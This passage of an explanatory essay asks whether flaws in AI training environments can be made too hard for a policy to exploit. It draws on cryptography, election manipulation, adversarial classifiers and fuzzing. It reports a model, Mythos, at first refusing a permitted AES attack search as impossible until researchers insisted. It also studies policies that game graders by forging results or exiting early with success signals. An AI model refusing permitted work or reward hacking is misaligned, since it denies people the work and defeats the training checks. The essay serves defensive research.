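This is an extreme case of the gap between asymptotic and concrete security. The algorithm casts doubt on how the problem's difficulty grows, but it doesn't make any deployed key easier to break. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of independent cryptographers, called the required computation "galactic" but expected improvements soon. Anthropic lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices and raised its confidence in unstructured ones, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026).

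Reductions offer no protection here. *Beyond LWE* (2026) explains that these systems are proven hard only if certain problems about structured lattices are hard, so progress on those problems weakens the assumption the proofs rest on. Unstructured lattices have fared better so far. In July 2026, ChatGPT-5.6 Sol found a second quantum algorithm, which solves a problem closely related to "learning with errors", the standard unstructured problem. The algorithm needs more samples than the known reductions can supply, so *A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026) concludes that it is not an attack on the standard problem.

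By early December 2026, AI systems had weakened an asymptotic assumption behind two standards, but no published result enabled anyone to break a standard in use. How reassuring this is depends partly on failed attempts that nobody has published. Chris Peikert, a member of the review group, has asked AI laboratories to publish theirs, because cryptographers judge a scheme by the attacks it has survived. A failed attempt is informative only if the model really tried. Mythos at first refused to look for a better attack on AES on the grounds that none was possible, and found one only after researchers insisted.

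A hardness assumption has less to withstand in a training environment than in a bank. A bank's encrypted records may have to stay secret for decades, but a forged test result is useful to a policy only during training. The policy also has to forge the result with the computers it can reach, so a quantum attack is no threat if the policy can't reach a quantum computer. Designers who worry about structured lattices can require a second signature from SLH-DSA, a NIST standard that FedScoop's *NIST releases three encryption standards to prepare for future quantum attacks* describes as a backup based on different mathematics. The policy would then have to break both schemes to forge a result.

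Policies are more likely to bypass the mathematics than to break it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* quotes a similar view of human attackers, that they very rarely attack the cryptography itself and usually attack its implementation. Mythos had found and exploited flaws in almost every piece of software Anthropic's researchers gave it, including several major cryptographic libraries, before it found any weakness in an algorithm.

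## Whether finding ordinary flaws could be a hard problem

Signatures and hashes protect an environment because someone deliberately built a hard problem into it. Most flaws arise by accident, for instance when a programmer leaves a test file editable or a grading model turns out to have a weakness for certain phrases. Could flaws that nobody planted also be infeasible to find? Nobody appears to have published a full argument on this for training environments, but a short negative one runs as follows:

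1. Cryptographic hardness assumptions concern problems drawn at random from a known distribution.
2. Ordinary flaws come from no known distribution.
3. No reduction turns the discovery of an ordinary flaw into the solution of a problem believed to be hard.
4. So no hardness assumption now available covers ordinary flaws.

The conclusion is about what anyone can justify, so some ordinary flaws may still be extremely hard to find, even if nobody has good grounds for relying on that difficulty.

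### How well the premises hold

Factoring shows why the distribution matters. Half of all whole numbers are even, so finding a factor of a random number is often trivial. The hardness assumption is about products of two large random primes. SHA-256 is an exception because it is a single fixed function, not a random draw from a distribution, and people trust it because it has survived years of public attack. A typical training environment has no comparable record, since it is new and private and its auditors may spend only a few dollars on each task.

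Ordinary flaws have no known distribution when humans write the environments, but this is less clearly true when a language model writes them, because anyone with the same model and instructions can generate as many examples as they like. But a known distribution is not enough to show that finding flaws is hard. Choosing longer primes makes a factoring problem harder, whereas no known setting makes the accidental flaws in generated environments harder to find. The distribution may even help the searcher, who can generate practice environments and learn which mistakes the model tends to make.

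As the file task showed, a reduction for a whole environment would have to cover every exploit, including those in the software that the grader depends on. No such reduction is known, but someone could still prove one for some class of environments.

Designers could also assume, without a reduction, that exploits in a certain kind of environment are infeasible to find, as cryptographers assume that AES is secure. Such an assumption gains credibility when skilled people try to refute it and fail, so it matters whether they could prove that they had succeeded. Cryptographers call an assumption *falsifiable* if an attacker who breaks it can prove this by winning a game against an efficient challenger. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) explains that its definition of security for image classifiers and similar programs can have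 this property, because the challenger has the correct label and can check whether an attacker has won. For a training environment, the challenger would have to recognise an exploit.

### Exploits that come with evidence

In the median task, a searcher can prove that a function is an exploit by supplying a list on which it gives the wrong answer. Computer scientists call such evidence a *witness*. Anyone can then check that the function passes the four tests and compare its answer on the new list with the true median. The grader cannot make this comparison unless it is given such a list.

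*P* is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and *NP* is the class of problems whose solutions have witnesses that it can check in polynomial time. Most researchers believe that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. When exploits have short witnesses, finding one is an NP search problem, so if P equalled NP, a polynomial-time algorithm could find an exploit wherever one existed. The claim that exploits exist but no polynomial-time searcher can find them therefore implies P ≠ NP, so nobody can currently prove it without an assumption.

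P ≠ NP would not be enough either, because it means only that every fast algorithm fails on some instances of the hardest NP problems. Designers need searchers to fail on nearly all the environments they draw. In 1995 the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo described a possible world he called Heuristica, where P ≠ NP but NP problems are easy on average. In that world, a few environments might have flaws that no fast searcher could find, but no practical way of drawing environments would reliably produce them.

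Garg and colleagues prove a result of this kind for classifiers, the programs that assign labels to inputs. An attacker tries to make a small change to an input so that the classifier mislabels it. Suppose that efficient attackers succeed with probability at most α, attackers with unlimited computation succeed with probability at least β, and β is noticeably larger than α. Then NP contains problems that are hard on average. The proof builds them from the classifier:

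1. Train the classifier and draw a labelled example.
2. Write a logical formula whose solutions are exactly the small changes that make the classifier mislabel the example.
3. Repeat this many times, and combine the formulas into one problem that asks for solutions to a share of them halfway between α and β.
4. Draw many of these combined problems and ask for solutions to all of them.

The final problem nearly always has a solution, because more than the required share of the formulas can be solved. But an efficient algorithm has a negligible chance of finding one.

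The same reasoning should apply to environments that designers can generate efficiently and whose exploits have witnesses. If such environments were safe only because searchers lacked the computation to find the exploits, they would be a source of hard problems. Garg and colleagues leave open whether this kind of hardness is enough to build cryptographic tools such as one-way functions.

One counterexample can show that a program is wrong, but failing to find one in a limited search does not show that the program is right. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, proves that deciding whether a policy is safe on every input is *coNP-complete*, which places it among the hardest problems in which a counterexample proves that the answer is no. The proof turns a logical formula into a policy that is safe exactly when the formula is always true. Yao argues that this worst-case result matters in practice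 because capable AI systems will seek out edge cases. But a capable system seeks out the worst inputs to one policy, whereas the theorem concerns the policies that are hardest to check. The policies people train might be much easier to check.

### Exploits that nobody can recognise

Now suppose the task is to advise a customer, and a language model grades the advice. There is no proof as simple as a list of numbers that the advice was bad, and experts may disagree about whether it was. An auditor who cannot recognize an exploit has a harder problem than an NP search.

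The policy avoids this difficulty because it only has to find an answer that the grader accepts. The grader checks answers quickly, so the policy's search stays within NP, and an accepted answer earns the same reward whether or not it is honest. An unclear intended outcome therefore makes the auditors' work harder without protecting the environment from gaming. It also makes a hardness assumption almost impossible to test, because a failed attack is evidence for the assumption only if people would have noticed a successful one.

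### Elections that are rarely hard to manipulate

Voting theorists have studied unplanted flaws and limited computation for decades. Suppose nine people vote for one of three candidates. Anna and Ben have four votes each, and ties go to Anna. The ninth voter likes Cleo best and Anna least. An honest vote for Cleo lets Anna win, but a vote for Ben makes him the winner. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem states that every voting rule that can elect at least three candidates allows such *manipulation* in some situations, unless one voter always decides the result. Nobody plants these opportunities, which follow from what voting rules are meant to do.

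In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proposed protecting elections by making manipulation hard to compute. They found a voting rule under which finding a profitable false vote is *NP-hard* (at least as hard as every problem in NP) when the number of candidates can grow. Other researchers found more such rules, and ways to make manipulation PSPACE-hard. But these results show only that no efficient algorithm succeeds every time.

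Conitzer and Sandholm (2006), in *Nonexistence of Voting Rules That Are Usually Hard to Manipulate*, give a simple algorithm that succeeds in most cases. A group of manipulators first tries any set of votes and notes the winner, say Anna. Then, for each other candidate in turn, they all rank that candidate first and Anna last, and run the voting rule again to see whether the winner changes. The algorithm needs only one run of the rule per candidate. It always works if two conditions hold:

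- the manipulators can make exactly two candidates win
- if a candidate can win at all, ranking that candidate first and Anna last stops Anna from winning.

If Ben is the other possible winner, putting him first and Anna last stops Anna from winning, so Ben wins. Therefore, no efficiently computable rule can satisfy these conditions in most manipulable elections and still be hard to manipulate in most of them.

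Conitzer and Sandholm tested how often the conditions hold in samples of 1,000 manipulable elections. With three candidates, one manipulator and votes that loosely followed a "correct" ranking, the share of elections that met the conditions approached 100% under every common rule they studied as the number of voters grew. With completely random votes, the share still rose above 70% for each rule. These figures are lower bounds. The problem can be much harder when manipulators can make any one of three candidates win. For a group whose votes have different weights, it is NP-complete under some common rules, so the algorithm cannot extend to every such case unless P = NP.

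The second condition holds for most rules because a vote for a candidate ought to help that candidate, and manipulators can use this to decide what to try. A useful grader has a similar property when it gives more reward for partial progress, since a policy looking for an exploit can follow the same signal. Conitzer and Sandholm also considered rules that are slow to compute. They think this is unpromising because officials have to compute the winner, and manipulators can use the same program. In a footnote, they mention a rule that would always be hard to manipulate because it counts a vote only if the vote contains the solution to a hard factoring problem. They do not consider this rule satisfactory, because it would also prevent honest voters' votes from counting.

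Another approach is to ask how often a random false vote helps. Friedgut, Kalai and Nisan (2008), in *Elections Can be Manipulated Often*, consider three candidates, *n* voters with random preferences, and any rule that treats the candidates alike. Let M_i be the probability that voter *i* gains by replacing their true ranking with a random one. If the rule differs from every dictatorship in at least a fraction ε of elections, then

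M_1 + M_2 + … + M_n ≥ *C*ε²,

where *C* is a positive constant. At least one voter therefore gains with probability *C*ε²/*n* or more, so repeated guessing would find opportunities without any clever algorithm. Two later papers, *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) and *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (2011), drop the requirement that the rule treat candidates alike.

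Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, extend the result to *q* ≥ 4 candidates. They prove that a random election is manipulable with probability at least

10⁻⁴ ε² *n*⁻³ *q*⁻³⁰,

and conclude that computational hardness cannot hide manipulation completely. Asymptotically this is bad news for the defence, because the bound shrinks only polynomially. With 100 voters, four candidates and ε = 0.1, however, it is about 1 in 10³⁰. Real rules are far easier to manipulate than this. When the candidate with the most first places wins, a single voter can manipulate roughly one election in √*n*, or on the order of 1% with 10,000 voters.

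These election results show that an NP-hardness proof does not guarantee that typical cases are hard, but they do not show that ordinary flaws in graders are easy to find. A voter ranking four candidates has only 24 possible ballots, whereas a policy can submit an enormous number of programs, and a random one almost never does anything useful. Designers can also choose their tasks, while election officials have no control over voters' preferences. Friedgut and colleagues note that no theorem of their kind can cover every distribution, because a distribution could contain only elections that nobody can manipulate. Designers could similarly train only on tasks without exploits if they could identify them.

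### Classifiers that are safe only from bounded attackers

Training also gives classifiers flaws that nobody planted. For example, an attacker can often change an image slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) proves that, for a broad class of problems, limiting the attacker's computation does not make such changes infeasible to find.

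Their theorem concerns inputs made of *n* independent parts. If a classifier is wrong on some constant fraction of random inputs, a polynomial-time attacker can make it wrong on nearly all of them by changing about √*n* parts of each. For example, suppose an input consists of 10,000 random bits, and the classifier errs whenever more than 5,100 of them are ones, which happens about 2% of the time. The number of ones has a standard deviation of only 50, so over 99% of inputs have at least 4,851. An attacker can therefore make the classifier err on almost any input by changing at most 250 zeros to ones, or 2.5% of the bits.

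In this example, the bits to change are obvious. Mathematicians already knew that error regions of any shape lie close to nearly every input, but they did not know how to find the nearby errors quickly. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's attacker goes through the input part by part, using random samples to estimate how changing each part affects the chance of an error. It must be able to query the classifier, look up correct labels and draw random inputs, but it does not need to know how the classifier works. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) extends the attack to classifiers whose error rate is as low as one divided by a power of *n*.

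Garg and colleagues then showed that the result depends on the parts being independent. They start from any classifier that unlimited attackers can fool, and attach a digital signature and the public key for checking it to every input. An error-correcting code protects the key, so an attacker cannot replace it by making small changes to the input. The new classifier rejects any input whose signature is invalid and otherwise gives the old classifier's answer.

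All the old classifier's flaws remain. An attacker with unlimited computation can change the input, search for a matching signature and fool the new classifier. An efficient attacker would have to forge a signature, so its chance of success is at most negligibly higher than the old classifier's ordinary error rate. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's attack does not apply, because a signature depends on the rest of the input. In a second construction, the classifier cannot reject inputs. Efficient attackers almost never fool it, but unlimited ones do so half the time.

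Here a hardness assumption clearly covers flaws that nobody planted. The reduction works because a trusted source creates and signs the original input, and the attacker only alters it. In a training environment, designers can protect their own test files this way, but the policy writes the submission. A signer would have to check that each submission achieves the intended outcome before signing it, and a signer who could do that would already be a reliable grader. Garg and colleagues leave open whether limits on computation help protect classifiers for natural tasks such as recognising images.

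Computational hardness can also hinder the defender. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) proves that finding a robust classifier can be computationally hard even when one exists, assuming only that some ordinary learning problems are hard. An attacker only needs to find one flaw in the defender's classifier, not solve the defender's problem. Similarly, building a sound grader may be harder than exploiting a flawed one.

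### Tests based on what AI cannot do

A CAPTCHA is a test, such as reading distorted letters, that people pass easily and programs are supposed to fail. Luis von Ahn, Manuel Blum and colleagues gave it a definition modelled on cryptography in 2003. They call an AI problem hard if no existing program solves it at a stated success rate within a stated time, and AI researchers agree that such a program would be difficult to write. A test is secure if any program that passes it too often could be used to solve the hard problem.

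Such a test has a reduction, and its distribution is known because a computer draws the letters and distorts them at random. Its weakness is the assumption that the underlying problem is hard for computers. In 2014, researchers at Google reported that a neural network could read the hardest category of distorted text in reCAPTCHA, a widely used version, with 99.8% accuracy. Von Ahn and colleagues had presented the possibility of breaking a CAPTCHA as an advantage, since doing so would at least solve a useful problem in AI.

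For a training environment, the corresponding assumption would be that finding an exploit takes more ingenuity than the policy has. This might well be true when training begins. But reinforcement learning is meant to make the policy better at solving difficult problems. A policy that gets better at debugging software probably also gets better at finding bugs in graders, so the assumption is most likely to fail when training succeeds.

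### The rising cost of new flaws

Software testers have measured how hard it is to find flaws that nobody planted. *Fuzzing* runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watches for crashes. In 2020, Marcel Böhme and Brandon Falk published an analysis of more than four years of processor time spent fuzzing almost 300 open-source programs. Twice as many machines found the same flaws in half the time. But finding a steadily growing number of *new* flaws in the same time took exponentially more machines, so each additional flaw might require doubling the number of machines.

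Finding ordinary flaws can be hard when some are far rarer than others. Suppose a random input triggers one flaw with probability 1 in 1,000, another with probability 1 in 2,000, the next with probability 1 in 4,000, and so on. A million random inputs will find about 10 flaws, and a thousand times as many inputs will find only about 20.

The work of finding flaws grows exponentially, as does the work of guessing a secret key, but here the defender must do that work. Each additional flaw an auditor removes doubles the auditor's work, while an attacker needs only one flaw that the auditor missed. If the auditor has removed the first 10 flaws in the example, a policy that tries two million inputs has about an 86% chance of triggering the eleventh.

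Böhme and Falk's result also concerns fuzzers, which largely search by trial and error. A searcher that reads the source code may see at once which input causes a crash. It could find the forgotten test mode the same way if the grader's code contains the secret string. Estimates of search effort based on random testing can therefore be wrong by a factor of billions.

The vulnerabilities AI systems found in cryptographic libraries in 2026 suggest that this matters in practice, because people test those libraries far more thoroughly than they test a typical grader. Mythos's attack on HAWK also suggests this, because nobody had planted the symmetry it exploited. These reports count only the flaws the systems found, so they cannot show how many remain or that a stronger system would find them all.

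Any one reasoning model may still need more search to find each new flaw, because it finds the flaws that are easiest for it first. The diminishing returns in Zeng and colleagues' hardening study fit this pattern. But different flaws may be easy for a new model. If so, the search effort that an auditor measured with last year's model is a poor guide to how much this year's policy will need.

### Making exploits cost more than honest work

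Designers might require only that, at every budget, a policy can get at least as much reward from honest work as from looking for exploits. This is weaker than requiring that exploits be infeasible to find. It is in effect the reward form with ε = 0 at every budget, stated in terms of effort. An exploit may then be quite easy to find, as long as doing the task properly is easier.

The weaker goal has an advantage over a fixed limit on computation. If an honest repair takes one unit of computation and an exploit takes three, hardware that is a hundred times faster speeds up both, but the repair still takes less computation. A policy that becomes more capable in general may likewise improve at both. The designers would not need to know how much computation future policies will have, or to find a problem that is infeasible for everyone.

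The comparison has to include the whole training run, because a policy can reuse what it learns. Suppose an exploit takes 10,000 units to discover and 0.1 units per use afterwards, while honest work costs one unit per task. After about 11,100 tasks, the exploit has become cheaper overall. A large run may contain millions of attempts, so a high cost of discovery protects an environment only if the exploit works on few tasks. (Learning honest skills also has an initial cost, which a full comparison would include.)

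On the hardest tasks, the goal may be impossible to meet. Honest work takes more effort as tasks get harder, but the effort needed for many exploits hardly changes. Ending a program early with a signal of success takes the same few lines whether the task is to repair a median function or to write a new compiler. Suppose honest work takes 1 unit of effort at level 0 and doubles with each level of difficulty, while an exploit takes 1,000 units at every level. Honest work takes less effort than the exploit through level 9, where it takes 512 units, but more at level 10, where it takes 1,024.

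Yet Barber and Denain's interviewees want to train on hard tasks, which a model solves only occasionally, so results on easier tasks may look too favourable. On the hardened Terminal Bench tasks, Opus 5 succeeded more often by honest work than by cheating, even when it had the grader's source code, but a weaker model could already solve all of them.

Measuring how much search honest work and exploits require is a further problem. Designers can show that honest work requires little enough search by measuring a single honest method. To show that exploits require enough search, they need a lower bound that holds for every exploit, including those nobody has thought of. An audit provides only an upper bound, the search required by the easiest exploit the auditors found. It can therefore refute the claim that honest work requires less search than any exploit, but it cannot establish that claim.

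Designers could hold back a hard task until the policy can solve it honestly with reasonable effort. This would reduce the incentive to cheat, but the policy would lose practice on problems just beyond its ability. Designers could also reserve the hardest levels for factoring, formal proof and other tasks whose answers can be verified directly.
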